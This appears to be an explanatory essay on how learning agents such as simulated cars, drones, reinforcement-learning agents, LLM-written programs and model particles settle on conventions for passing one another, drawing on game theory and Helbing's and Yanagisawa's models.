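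The car has little time to get across, because at cruising speed the gap closes from 200 units to 100 in about 90 steps. If the other car holds its line, moving 20 units sideways in that time means driving about 24° off the road's direction, while moving 5 units takes only about 6°. A car should therefore keep its habit when the other car is nearly dead ahead, but may lose it when the other car is well over on the habitual side. That would explain how cars can both keep their first side and switch quickly, but Andrejić and Vanchurin don't report the offsets needed to test this.

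### An input that tells left from right

A fifth input could remove much of the need for a habit. *Rem3Di* (Wedig, Burton and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with molecules that are mirror images of each other. Such molecules have the same energy, so models built to predict energy can use inputs that don't distinguish them. But the molecules can differ in toxicity and drug activity, so *Rem3Di* adds pseudoscalars, numbers that stay the same under rotation but change sign in a mirror.

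On a flat plane, the cross product of the car's heading and the arrow to the other car also distinguishes left from right. If the heading has length 1, the cross product is the sideways offset: +20 for a car 20 units to the left, −20 for one 20 units to the right, and 0 for one dead ahead. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change this value, so it fits the scheme of using only rotation-invariant inputs.

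With this input, fixed weights could encode the rule "turn away from the side the other car is on". Two cars meeting head-on with a small offset would each have the other on the same side, so both would turn to their own left or both to their own right, and they would pass without a shared convention. A side convention would still help only when the offset was close to zero or when sensor errors gave the two cars opposite signs for it.

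The side habits in the simulation may therefore arise in large part because its designers left out the fifth input. An easy test would be to add that input and check whether the habits weaken. They might not disappear, since a network can have the information and still settle on a fixed side.

### Habit and precedent

People can also turn one successful meeting into a rule, but in a different way. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies players who want the same outcome and repeatedly face the same coordination game. In part of the analysis, the players have no common labels for their options, so they can't plan to meet at "left" because neither knows which of the other's options that word refers to.

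With two options, each player's best plan is to choose between them with equal probability until their choices match. The match then serves as a precedent. In *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, Goyal and Janssen (1996) describe the two ways to continue. Both players can repeat the actions that worked, or both can alternate between the two matching pairs.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, proved that two people trying to pass on a pavement need at least two attempts on average, which they can achieve by each tossing a coin, and that no method guarantees they will ever succeed. Coordinating is easier with three options, because if the players choose different ones in the first round, exactly one remains untried and both can choose it in the second. On the pavement, a failed attempt leaves no untried option, so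 only a success can guide the next choice.

Even a successful round may not establish a convention. Goyal and Janssen object that players can't tell from a precedent how to continue, since repeating and alternating work equally well if both players do the same. If one repeats while the other alternates, they will fail in the next round. More evidence doesn't necessarily help. In one of their examples, a player sees the other choose the same action any number of times and still expects a switch in the next round, because of their initial beliefs. Goyal and Janssen conclude that some convention must already exist for players to learn another.

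In *An experimental investigation of optimal learning in coordination games*, Blume and Gneezy (2000) found evidence of optimal learning in laboratory games when they limited both the information people had and the mental effort the task required. Irrelevant information could interfere with learning, and people didn't always use the best strategy even when only one strategy was best.

A car avoids Goyal and Janssen's problem because its learning rule already determines how past meetings affect its later choices. An update that pushes it right makes it more likely to turn right when similar inputs recur. None of the four inputs counts meetings, so the car has no simple way to learn to alternate. Human players would have to decide for themselves how to use past meetings, but the designers settled this for the car without having to think about it.

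A car can also develop a bias toward one side from a swerve that turns out badly, because it updates its weights before it moves, using the loss it predicts for the next step. Players following a precedent instead wait to see whether their choices matched, and only a match counts as a precedent.

A precedent also guides only the players who know about it, so a stranger has no reason to choose the side that two others have settled on. By contrast, a car has no separate memory for each partner, so it carries its tendency to swerve to one side from one meeting into the next, even when the other car has learned to swerve the opposite way.

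## What happens when two habits match and when they do not

Andrejić and Vanchurin illustrate two meetings between cars that have already formed habits, one where the habits match and one where they are opposite.

### Two meetings on the open plane

In the matched example, each car turns to its own left and they pass. The paper shows their paths but not their speeds or angles, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose one car is heading north and the other south, and each turns 30° and moves 0.5 units per time step. The northbound car drifts west at 0.25 units per step and the southbound car drifts east at the same rate, so the sideways gap between them grows by 0.5 units per step. After 280 steps the gap is 140 units, the width of one car, and the cars are only about 240 units closer along the road.

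In the mismatched example, one car turns left and the other turns right. At the same speeds and angles, both would drift west at 0.25 units per step. The sideways gap would stay at zero while the gap along the road closed as fast as before, so the cars would still collide, but further west. In the published example, the car that turned left slows down and passes behind the other, which keeps going.

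If that meeting was roughly head-on, the car that slowed down didn't pass on its preferred side. For example, if the northbound car slowed down, it had to go behind a car that had moved further west. That put the other car on its left, as when drivers pass in a country that keeps right. The car that kept going had turned right, so the two cars passed according to its habit.

The encounter could also change the habit of the car that gave way. The loss gradient pushes a car away from the side the other car is on. Here each car has the other on its left, so the gradient pushes both to the right, which strengthens the habit of keeping right and weakens the habit of keeping left.

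A matched meeting has the half-turn symmetry described earlier, but a mismatched one is its own mirror image, with the mirror lying across the road halfway between the cars. If both cars brake equally, or swerve further by the same amount, they keep the mirror symmetry and stay on a collision course, so one of them has to do something different. In the simulation, each car has its own network, speed and destination, and any of these could lead the cars to act differently.

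Meetings are much more efficient when the two cars' habits match, but this finding will remain qualitative until someone compares each car's travel time with the time the same trip takes when no other cars are on the plane.

### How often habits match

Suppose a share p of drivers always keep left, the rest always keep right, and two drivers meet at random. Both keep left with probability p² and both keep right with probability (1 − p)², so the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)².

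| Share keeping left | Meetings that match | Mismatches for a left-keeper | Mismatches for a right-keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 40% | 60% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 82% | 10% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% | 1% | 99% |

The share of meetings that match rises faster as the majority habit spreads. Increasing the share of agents with that habit from 50% to 60% adds only two percentage points, while going from 90% to 99% adds sixteen. A population can therefore have a clear majority and still have nearly as many failed meetings as one whose members choose sides at random.

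A driver in the minority has a strong incentive to switch, and switching also helps most other drivers. If 45 of 50 cars keep left and five keep right, 225 of the 1,225 pairs are mismatched. When one right-keeper switches, it matches the 45 left-keepers but not the four remaining right-keepers, and the number of mismatched pairs falls to 184.

The incentive to join the majority depends on which car loses time in a mismatch. The car that kept going in the published example may have lost very little. A right-keeper that always keeps going while others pass behind it has little reason to switch, even if nearly all its meetings are mismatched.

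In the pedestrian model described earlier, a pair that fails can try again, and the same formula applies if both walkers choose afresh at each attempt. They need two attempts on average if they toss coins, but only about 1.02 if each goes right 99% of the time.

Two drivers with fixed habits pass each other at the first attempt if their habits match, and never pass if they don't, however often they try. If 90% of drivers always keep left and the rest always keep right, 82% of random pairs pass and the other 18% are stuck until one driver yields or changes sides.

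Many habits lie between these extremes. Suppose each driver follows their own habit on 90% of attempts and does the opposite on the rest. Two drivers with the same habit need 1.2 attempts on average, and two with opposite habits need 5.6. If the population is evenly divided between the two habits, the overall average is 3.4, which is worse than the 2 attempts that drivers need when they choose by coin toss. With habits that hold 99% of the time, the average rises to about 26.

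How large a majority makes such habits better than tossing coins? Let a be the chance that two drivers with the same habit match on one attempt, so that two with opposite habits match with probability 1 − a. If a fraction m of pairs have the same habit, the average number of attempts is

m/a + (1 − m)/(1 − a)

This equals 2 when m = a, and falls below 2 when m is larger. Drivers with habits therefore do better than coin-tossers only if the share with the majority habit is larger than the reliability of the habits. If drivers follow their habits 90% of the time, more than 90% of them must share the same habit. The calculation assumes that nobody yields and nobody learns between attempts, but it shows how much harm firm habits can do before a population has agreed on a side.

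### Robots that dodge the same way

Robot designers also have to deal with meetings where the two habits do not match. Many navigation programs use a velocity obstacle, which is the set of velocities that would make a robot collide with another robot if the other kept its current velocity. The robot picks a velocity outside this set.

This method works well against an obstacle that doesn't react. When two robots both use it, each dodges, and the other's dodge makes its straight path safe again. Both then return to their straight paths and are back on a collision course. *Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* (2025) describes the resulting motion as a cycle between the robots' current and old velocities. The 50 simulated cars also assume that others will keep their velocities, but only for one time step.

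In *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, van den Berg, Lin and Manocha had each robot assume that the other reasons in a similar way, and so make only half the correction. If the robots need a relative sideways speed of 1 metre per second to pass, each contributes 0.5. This stops them from overcorrecting, but they still have to pick compatible sides. *Velocity Obstacle for Polytopic Collision Avoidance for Distributed Multi-robot Systems* (2023) says the method guarantees that the robots won't collide only if both choose the same side. Roboticists call the result of repeated failures to do so a reciprocal dance.

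In *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014), Conroy, Bareiss and colleagues measured how often this happens with real machines. Two people steered a pair of small drones straight at each other, about two metres above the ground. The drones didn't communicate. Each tracked the other with its own camera and corrected its operator's commands using a later version of the reciprocal method.

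| Behaviour | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed smoothly | 74 | 68.5% |
| Reciprocal dance | 28 | 25.9% |
| One drone failed to track the other | 6 | 5.5% |

None of the 108 trials ended in a collision. In a typical dance, the drones made one wrong move and then passed correctly.

These drones had no side habits. Each chose a side from the other's relative motion, much as a car could if it had an input that distinguishes left from right. With perfect sensors, the two drones would see exactly opposite relative velocities, so both would go to their own left or both to their own right. But when they are almost exactly head-on, a small sensing error can tip one drone's estimate to the left and the other's to the right. Conroy and colleagues express the condition for passing as a negative dot product between the two drones' corrections, which means the corrections point in roughly opposite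 directions. If the corrections point the same way, the product is positive and the drones dance from side to side in each other's path.

If independent sensing errors alone had decided which side each drone took, their choices would have clashed in about half the trials. The observed rate was about half that, so the cameras usually provided some useful information. They also became more accurate as the drones got closer, which explains why the dances were short. Conroy and colleagues argue that no existing way of allowing for sensor noise can prevent these dances unless the robots coordinate or communicate. A shared side habit would coordinate the robots in advance, though the researchers didn't test one.

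In the six trials where one drone lost track of the other, it flew straight on and its partner did all the avoiding. In each control cycle, the partner corrected only half of the remaining error, as if the other drone would correct the rest. That left half of the error after one cycle, a quarter after two and about 3% after five, so a drone that didn't react was fairly easy to pass.

Conroy and colleagues counted dances and collisions but didn't measure the delay. For heavier vehicles, the consequences could be much worse than lost time. Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, points out that people who block each other in a corridor can simply stop, while a vehicle with momentum may run out of room. In Johnson's simulation, a driver holds the throttle fully open as the car approaches a stationary cyclist, and a safety system repeatedly slows it down. The car's speed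 oscillates and it hits the cyclist, unless the limits on its motion gradually tighten as it gets closer. Because the cyclist never moves, the simulation provides evidence about the danger of repeated corrections in a heavy vehicle but doesn't measure what happens when two cars dodge each other.

The reciprocal method can divide the effort unequally. *Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* describes a version in which each robot's share is adjustable. At the extreme, one robot does all the avoiding and the other drives straight on. Their side habits then don't need to match, but the robots have to settle which one gives way.

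### One goes straight and the other gives way

Two learning agents can settle on a convention between themselves. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained a pair on a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent started at one edge and had to reach the opposite one. It received a reward for arriving, a large penalty for hitting the other agent or leaving by the wrong edge, and a small penalty for every frame it took. In one version the agents faced each other, and in another their paths crossed at right angles.

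Both agents were deep Q-networks, which learn to estimate the future reward from each possible action. Each agent's input was a set of images of the grid showing its own position, the other agent's position and the target edge. The input included recent frames so that the agent could detect motion.

Although the two agents started in symmetric positions, one learned to go straight to its target and the other learned to keep out of the first agent's way. When they faced each other, the second agent moved aside first, and when their paths crossed, it waited. Reddi and Vinnicombe report that whichever agent found the reward first became the one that went straight, so early chance determined the later behaviour, as it did with the cars' habits. The agent that went straight then shortened its route, while the other had to learn alongside an agent that already wouldn't move aside.

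They explain the result with three payoffs. An agent gets r_s if it goes straight and arrives, r_a if it avoids, and r_d if it collides, where r_s > r_a > r_d. Agent A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B goes straight | B avoids |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes straight** | r_d, r_d | r_s, r_a |
| **A avoids** | r_a, r_s | r_a, r_a |

If B goes straight, A does better by avoiding, and if B avoids, A does better by going straight. So in each of the two pure equilibria, one agent goes straight and the other avoids. Biologists call this game Hawks and Doves, after an aggressive and a peaceful strategy in animal contests. Unlike in the left–right game, each agent prefers a different equilibrium, the one in which it goes straight.

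The table leaves out left and right. When the agents faced each other, both could have moved half as far, each to its own left, and Reddi and Vinnicombe note that they had expected the agents to share the detour. Sharing would save distance on an open plane. Suppose two cars meet halfway through trips of 2,000 units and need 140 units of sideways clearance. If one car makes the whole detour, it travels about 20 extra units. If each moves 70 units sideways, each travels about 5 extra, or 10 in total. On a grid where agents can move only along rows and columns, a sideways step adds the same distance whichever agent takes it, so sharing saves nothing. This may be part of why no side rule appeared.

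Reddi and Vinnicombe don't report how many times they trained a pair or give values for the three payoffs. Their result shows that separate learners can settle into unequal roles, but not how often they do.

### Why a role may fail with a stranger

Suppose many pairs train separately on this grid, and each pair produces one agent that goes straight and one that avoids. If two agents picked at random from different pairs then meet, there is a 1 in 4 chance that both go straight and collide, a 1 in 4 chance that both avoid, and a 1 in 2 chance that one goes straight while the other avoids. Two avoiders might lose only a little time on open ground, but at a single-lane bridge both would wait.

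If a share h of the population always goes straight and the rest always take the other role, two agents who meet at random have complementary roles with probability 2h(1 − h), which is never more than one half. If everyone learns the same role, every meeting fails.

If a share p of agents keep left and the rest keep right, two agents chosen at random match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half and reaches 1 when everyone has the same habit. Agents trained in separate pairs could settle on different sides, and if half the pairs chose each side, strangers would match only half the time. That rate can rise as more agents adopt the same side, because an agent that keeps left can pass any other agent that keeps left, including those it has never met, whereas one that has learned only to go first matches only agents that have learned to wait.

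A visible cue removes this limit by letting every agent learn both roles. At Sugden's narrow bridge, where the nearer car goes first, the same driver can go first at one meeting and wait at the next. Even strangers can follow this rule, as long as both can see which car is nearer. The opposite rule, that the car further away goes first, would also assign the roles, so the drivers still face a coordination game. If a share p follows one rule and the rest follow the other, two drivers who meet agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

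### Stop-or-go rules at an intersection

*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) describes an older simulation in which a population learns such a rule. Vehicles arrive at an intersection from four directions, move one cell per time step, and leave. Each vehicle sees the cells to its left, in front and to its right, and the direction of any vehicle in them. When two vehicles are about to enter the same cell, each chooses to go or stop.

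If both vehicles go, they collide and each receives −6. If one goes and the other stops, the one that goes receives 5. A vehicle that stops receives −d^1.1, where d is the number of steps it has waited, with a minimum of −6. The penalty for stopping is therefore zero at first, about 5.9 after five steps, and the same as for a collision after six.

With equal traffic on both roads, north–south vehicles learned to go and east–west vehicles learned to stop in 508 of 1,000 runs. In the other 492, they learned the reverse. The number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin typically differs from 500 by about 16, so this result is what we would expect if nothing favoured either road.

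Traffic volume could determine which vehicles learned to stop. When the north–south road had 30% more traffic, the east–west vehicles learned to stop, which kept the average delay down. They took about 25,000 time steps to learn this rule. After Mashayekhi and colleagues reversed the traffic pattern, the vehicles learned the opposite rule in only about 6,000 steps. When two agents meet head-on on open ground, neither is on a busier road, so traffic volume can't decide between left and right.

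The rule worked between strangers because each vehicle's role depended on its visible direction of travel. Arriving vehicles also received the learned values of vehicles already travelling in the same direction, so they didn't have to learn the rule from their own collisions. They therefore weren't independent learners in the way the 50 cars were.

A rule that gives one road priority puts all the delay on the other. Mashayekhi and colleagues tried to correct this by penalizing vehicles with priority when they went ahead of a vehicle that had suffered much more delay, and called the penalty guilt. The number of vehicles that waited six steps, the longest delay, fell from 650 to 425. A keep-left or keep-right rule doesn't need this correction, since two drivers who keep to the same side make the same detour when they meet.

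### Two programs in a narrow tunnel

A visible cue isn't enough if the agents disagree about what it means. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested large language models on tasks that required cooperating with a partner they had never met. One task was based on a 2024 video of two Waymo driverless cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to yield to the other.

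The tunnel in this task is a row of five tiles. Two agents start at opposite ends and have to swap places. On each turn, both choose at the same time to move left, move right or stay. Every tile except the middle one has room for both agents. If they try to enter the middle tile together, neither moves, and they can't swap places across it either. The pair loses one point each turn until both have crossed. One agent must therefore wait beside the middle tile while the other comes through.

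In the main test, each model wrote a program with instructions for both ends of the tunnel. Hayler and colleagues then paired the instructions for one end from one program with those for the other end from another program. The best achievable result in practice was about −5, and they counted −20 or worse as a failure.

| Model | Both ends from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
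|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −5.00 | −68.33 | −34.83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −36.83 | −36.83 | −26.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5.00 | −5.00 | −17.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.33 | −5.67 | −13.33 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.17 | −5.17 | −17.06 |
| **Average** | −11.47 | −24.20 | −21.83 |

On average, 7% of crossings failed when one program controlled both ends, and 17% failed when programs from different models controlled them. One of Claude's programs made the agent travelling right wait, while one of GPT-5.2's gave that agent priority. Both rules were sensible and relied on a cue that both agents could see. But when these two programs are paired, the agents either both try to enter the middle tile or both wait beside it, depending on which program controls which end.

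Claude's score of −68.33 came from three pairings of its own programs, and two of those pairings failed. The same model can evidently choose either rule on different occasions, but three pairings are too few to estimate how often. All five models had successors by the time the paper appeared, but newer models didn't reliably do better in another of the paper's coordination games.

The models did well when they chose each move during the game instead of writing a program beforehand. In 50 games against a copy of itself, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −5.58 and never failed, and GPT-5.2 averaged −8.92 and failed in 2%. Playing a copy was an advantage, so these scores don't show how well different models would have done together.

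Hayler and colleagues also tried giving every model the same written advice to avoid arbitrary conventions and any assignment of roles that could just as well be reversed. For programs by different models, the average in the tunnel improved from −21.83 to −15.96, a difference not much larger than the uncertainty in either figure. For programs by the same model, it got slightly worse, from −24.20 to −27.57. This is unsurprising, because an efficient crossing requires one agent to go first and either could do so, so the agents have to make the kind of arbitrary choice that the advice discouraged.

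Agents can also take turns without a shared cue by choosing at random. If each goes or waits with equal probability, exactly one goes half the time, so they need two attempts on average. In another of the tasks, two agents had to cross a bridge that collapsed if both stayed on it for more than one turn. In a program by GPT-5.2, agents that stepped on together backed off at random until only one went ahead, while a program by Grok 4.1 Fast always sent the same numbered player first. When the same program controlled both agents, GPT-5.2's scored −12.84 on average and Grok's scored −9.00. With partners from other models, GPT-5.2's averaged −24.48 and Grok's averaged −172.53.

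## When many meetings produce a majority side

A mismatched meeting can push the car that gives way toward the other car's side. Each car in the minority has more of these meetings on average, but that alone doesn't make the majority grow, because a mismatched meeting can also change the majority car. Suppose 60% of cars keep right, and each mismatched meeting switches one of the two cars, chosen by a coin toss. Every such meeting involves one right-keeper and one left-keeper, so the right is as likely to gain a car as to lose one, and its expected share stays at 60%. A small population could still end up all on one side by chance, but that side would be the right only 60% of the time. A majority grows reliably only if mismatched meetings switch the minority car more than half the time.

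### Copying whatever works better

In Dirk Helbing's *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions*, the more common habit gains an advantage through imitation. Helbing, a physicist, published the resulting equation in several papers in the early 1990s, using pedestrians as the main example.

Let P be the share of walkers who pass on the right, and let a successful pass be worth A more than a failed one. As in the driving game, going right is then worth A(2P − 1) more on average than going left. This difference is negative if most walkers go left.

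Two processes change P:

- **Imitation.** Walkers meet in pairs and compare how well their habits work. If their habits differ, the one with the less successful habit adopts the other at a rate equal to the difference in success. The one with the more successful habit never switches. Mixed pairs form at a rate P(1 − P), so imitation changes P at the rate A(2P − 1)·P(1 − P).
- **Spontaneous switching.** Each walker also changes sides at a rate W, whatever the others do. Helbing attributes this to trial and error. The right loses walkers at the rate WP and gains them at the rate W(1 − P), a net change of −W(2P − 1).

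Adding the two gives

dP/dt = (2P − 1)[A·P(1 − P) − W]

which Helbing writes as

dP/dt = −2(P − 1/2)[W + A·P(P − 1)]

Imitation moves the population away from an even split, and spontaneous switching moves it back.

### The threshold

The share stops changing when either factor in the equation is zero. The first is zero at P = 1/2. The second is zero when P(1 − P) = W/A, a quadratic equation with the solutions

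P = (1 ± √κ)/2, where κ = 1 − 4W/A

Since P(1 − P) is never more than 1/4, a majority can persist only if W is less than a quarter of A.

To see which of these states is stable, let m = 2P − 1, the majority's lead over the minority. The equation then becomes

dm/dt = (A/2)·m·(κ − m²)

When the lead is small, m² is negligible, so the lead grows if κ is positive and shrinks if κ is negative. If it grows, it stops at m = √κ.

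If W/A = 0.1, then κ = 0.6 and √κ is about 0.775, so the population settles with about 89% on one side and 11% on the other. If W/A = 0.3, then κ = −0.2, which has no real square root, so the even split is the only resting point. A population that started with 89% on the right would move to 50%.

| W/A | Stable shares | Meetings that match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% and 1% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 95% and 5% | 90% |
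| 0.1 | 89% and 11% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 72% and 28% | 60% |
| 0.24 | 60% and 40% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 50% and 50% | 50% |

The last column follows from the condition P(1 − P) = W/A. Two walkers chosen at random mismatch with probability 2P(1 − P), so a settled population has a mismatch rate of exactly 2W/A.

The equation also gives a speed. Suppose A = 1, W = 0.1 and each walker compares habits with someone once per unit of time. A majority of 51% takes about 7.8 units to reach 60%, but only another 5.1 to reach 80%. (Helbing's factorised version of the equation leaves out a factor of A, which affects the speed but not the stable shares.)

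A walker overtaking someone who is going the same way can normally pass on either side, whatever that person's habit. Matching therefore brings no advantage, and A = 0. *A Mathematical Model for the Behavior of Pedestrians* (Helbing, 1991) accordingly predicts an even split between left and right for overtaking, even where walkers strongly prefer one side when they meet head-on.

The imitation step is a strong assumption for learning cars. Helbing's walkers know roughly how successful their own habit is and tell each other, whereas the 50 cars exchange no messages. The equation doesn't depend entirely on imitation, though. The 1991 version assumes only that a side becomes more likely, through learning, as more people use it. *Stochastic and Boltzmann-like models for behavioral changes* starts with walkers who sometimes copy the less successful habit and arrives at the same equation through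 an approximation.

For the cars, W would be the rate at which they change sides for reasons unrelated to the majority, such as meeting a car that is already well over on the side they usually take. Andrejić and Vanchurin report no data for estimating W or A, so we can't use the threshold to work out what their population did.

### What the average leaves out

A population that starts exactly at P = 1/2 stays there in Helbing's equation, even when that state is unstable. Real populations move away from it because they have a finite number of individuals, who switch sides at random moments. Helbing's *A stochastic behavioral model and a 'microscopic' foundation of evolutionary game theory* therefore calculates the probability of every possible split of a finite population.

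When κ is negative, these probabilities form a single peak at the even split. As κ reaches zero, the peak becomes very broad, so populations wander far from an even split without settling. When κ is positive, two peaks develop, one for a right-hand majority and one for a left-hand majority. The winning side is random, and Helbing notes that neighboring regions can end up with different conventions, as countries have with driving.

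When the distribution has two peaks, its average is misleading. If half of 100 separate populations with W/A = 0.1 settle at 89% on the right and the other half at 11%, the average is 50%, though no population settles near that figure.

Helbing found that the simplest equations for the average number of right-passers become unreliable once the variance in that number exceeds about 4% of the mean squared. If 50 agents each choose a side by coin toss, the mean is 25 and the variance is 12.5, which is already 2% of the mean squared. With only 50 cars, chance could matter a great deal near the threshold.

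### Particles that remember successful passes

*Coordination game in bidirectional flow* (Yanagisawa, 2016) replaced imitation with individual memory. Particles move in both directions around a ring of cells. Yanagisawa calls them right-going and left-going, but "eastbound" and "westbound" are harder to confuse with swerving right and left.

At each time step, the eastbound particles move first, then the westbound ones. A particle advances one cell if the next cell is empty and waits if that cell holds a particle heading the same way. If the cell holds an oncoming particle, each of the two swerves to its own right or left. They pass if both swerve right or both swerve left, and otherwise stay where they are.

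Each particle stores two numbers, a preference R for swerving right and a preference L for swerving left. Its choice rule is

probability of swerving right = e^R / (e^R + e^L)

The probability depends only on the difference D = R − L. It is 50% when D = 0, 73% when D = 1, 95% when D = 3 and over 99% when D = 5.

The preferences change at every step:

- R becomes (1 − φ)R + 1 if the particle has just passed someone on the right, and (1 − φ)R otherwise.
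- L becomes (1 − φ)L + 1 if it has just passed someone on the left, and (1 − φ)L otherwise.

Here φ is the forgetting rate. With φ = 0.06, a particle loses 6% of each preference per step. A particle that passed on the right at every step would approach R = 1/φ, or about 16.7. A failed meeting adds nothing to either preference.

These rules favor the more common habit without any particle copying another. If most particles swerve right, a particle that also swerves right passes more often, so it receives more reinforcement than one that swerves left.

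### How much forgetting a shared side can survive

To find an idealised threshold, suppose that all particles have the same preferences and each meets another at every step. If each swerves right with probability p, a meeting succeeds on the right with probability p² and on the left with probability (1 − p)². Each step therefore adds p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1 to the difference D on average.

With Yanagisawa's choice rule, 2p − 1 equals tanh(D/2), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The difference therefore changes according to

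D(t + 1) = (1 − φ)·D(t) + tanh(D(t)/2)

For small D, tanh(D/2) is close to D/2, so

D(t + 1) ≈ (3/2 − φ)·D(t)

A slight lean to one side grows when 3/2 − φ is greater than 1, that is, when φ is less than 0.5. Yanagisawa solved the idealised equations numerically and found the same threshold. The two preferences are equal when φ is above 0.5, and one is larger when φ is below it.

The simulated particles kept a shared side only when they forgot much less than the idealised equation allows. At φ = 0.3, the equation has a steady state in which about 95% of swerves go to the favored side. In Yanagisawa's ring of 50 cells, no shared side lasted at φ = 0.3 at any density, but one did at most densities when φ was 0.06.

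The idealised equation omits chance, which is very disruptive on a ring. When one particle swerves left among others that swerve right, it blocks the particle it meets and soon all the particles behind them. The blocked particles have no successful meetings, so they keep forgetting, which makes further mistakes more likely.

Yanagisawa tested rings of 2, 6, 50 and 1,000 cells, where the number of particles heading each way was half the number of cells. The shared side collapsed at a lower forgetting rate in larger rings, because a larger population is more likely to contain a particle that swerves the wrong way. One would expect the opposite from Helbing's model, where random switches tend to cancel out in a large population. The difference probably arises because particles on a ring can't go around a blockage. Cars on an open plane can, so the result for large rings may not apply to them.

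### Too little traffic and too much

Particles forget at every time step but learn only when they pass each other, so they must meet often for a shared side to emerge. No shared side emerged at either low or high densities.

In thin traffic, a particle's preference fades too much between meetings. With φ = 0.08, if a particle passes someone on the right every 25 steps, its preference for the right fades to about 0.15 by the next meeting, so it has only a 54% chance of swerving right. If it passes someone every two steps, its preference before each meeting is about 6, and it swerves right more than 99% of the time.

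In a jam, particles spend most of their time stuck behind others heading the same way and can't reach oncoming ones. At φ = 0.06, the shared side survived when particles filled up to 80% of the cells in each direction, counting the two directions separately, but at 86% it had collapsed.

Yanagisawa also measured the flow, the average number of particles that move per step divided by the number of cells. To interpret it, he compared it with a standard model of one-way traffic in which a particle hops into an empty cell ahead with probability q. If ρ is the fraction of cells filled in each direction, the total flow for both directions is

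J = 1 − √(1 − 4qρ(1 − ρ))

When the particles shared a side, the simulated flow was close to the curve for q = 1, as if there were no oncoming traffic. When they didn't, the flow at densities of 0.5 and above was close to the curve for q = 0.5, the chance that two particles choosing sides by coin toss match. At lower densities, no single hopping probability fitted because the particles made many moves into empty cells.

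The gain in flow can be much larger than the gain in matches. At ρ = 0.5, the formula gives a flow of 1 for q = 1 and about 0.29 for q = 0.5. The flow more than triples when the chance of passing doubles, because each failed meeting also delays the particles behind.

### When more oncoming traffic helps

The two directions need not carry equal traffic. Yanagisawa ran the 50-cell ring at φ = 0.08 with eastbound particles in half the cells and varied the number of westbound particles. With no westbound particles, the eastbound flow was 0.5, its maximum. A single westbound particle made it drop sharply, but it recovered once westbound particles filled more than about 30% of the cells.

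The lone westbound particle meets eastbound ones all the time, but each of the 25 eastbound particles meets it at most once every 25 steps on average. As in the example above, the eastbound particles have largely forgotten their preference by the next meeting. Adding westbound particles creates more obstacles, but it also makes meetings frequent enough for the eastbound particles to maintain a shared side.

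This effect has a limit. With eastbound particles in 80% of the cells, their flow recovered when westbound density reached about 0.4 and fell again at about 0.7, when neither group could move freely enough to keep meeting the other. With eastbound particles in only 20% of the cells, their flow stayed at about 0.2 until westbound density passed 0.5, and then fell.

### A test of lasting, not of starting

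Every particle in Yanagisawa's simulations began with R = 100 and L = 0, which gave it about a 4 in 10⁴⁴ chance of swerving left at its first meeting. The simulations therefore started with a complete right-hand convention and tested whether it lasted, not whether particles with no preference would develop one.

Where the right-hand rule survived, the particles maintained it through their own meetings, not through their starting values. At φ = 0.06, a preference of 100 fades to less than 0.01 within about 150 steps unless successful passes renew it, and Yanagisawa discarded the first 10,000 steps in most runs.

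Showing that a convention can arise from nothing is harder, because particles might acquire opposite habits and keep them. Suppose half the particles firmly prefer the right, half firmly prefer the left, and each meets a random opponent at every step. A right-swerver passes half its opponents and learns nothing from the rest. Its preference for the right averages about 0.5/φ, or 8.3 at φ = 0.06, so it swerves right more than 99.9% of the time. The left-swervers' preference is equally strong, so the population stays split even though half of all meetings fail.

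A ring might end this split. Two particles with opposite habits would block each other, and both habits would fade until one particle happened to swerve the other way. Runs starting with neutral or mixed preferences would show whether this is enough to produce a convention.

Yanagisawa's main measure, the unified ratio, would not be enough on its own in such a test. It is the size of the particles' average lean to one side, so it is zero both when no particle has a preference and when half firmly prefer the left and half the right. Yanagisawa also measured how much the particles' probabilities of swerving right differed. This spread increased where the unified ratio dropped, so the particles there weren't all equally undecided.

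In an appendix, Yanagisawa also let the particles learn from mismatches, by strengthening their preference for the side that would have matched their opponent. This made no clear difference to where the shared side survived. A possible reason is that, in the idealised equation, when all particles are alike, a particle that learns from every meeting adds p to R and 1 − p to L on average. This changes D by 2p − 1, the same as when it learns only from matches.

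Learning from failures could make a large difference to a split population, though. A particle that learns this way strengthens R whenever its opponent goes right and L whenever its opponent goes left. In an evenly split population, R and L would become about equally strong, and particles would lose their firm habits. Yanagisawa left for future work the question of how learning from failures affects the way particles reach their final state.

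### Learning from a sample of the past

Particles that learn from failure are in effect keeping a record of what others do. In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Peyton Young (1993) had already studied players who use such a record to make their choices. He showed that through this process, called adaptive play, a group can learn to coordinate with only a little rationality and without the common knowledge that Lewis's definition of a convention requires.

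*Evolution of Social Conventions* (2011), a teaching chapter, applies adaptive play to driving on the left or right:

1. Two drivers from a large population meet.
2. Each looks at a random sample of s meetings from the most recent m.
3. Each chooses the side that was more common in the sample, or tosses a coin if there is a tie.
4. With a small probability ε, a driver ignores the sample and picks a side at random.
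5. The new meeting enters the record and the oldest one drops out.

The third step gives the more common side its advantage. If 60% of the recorded choices are to the right, a driver who takes a large sample will go right much more than 60% of the time.

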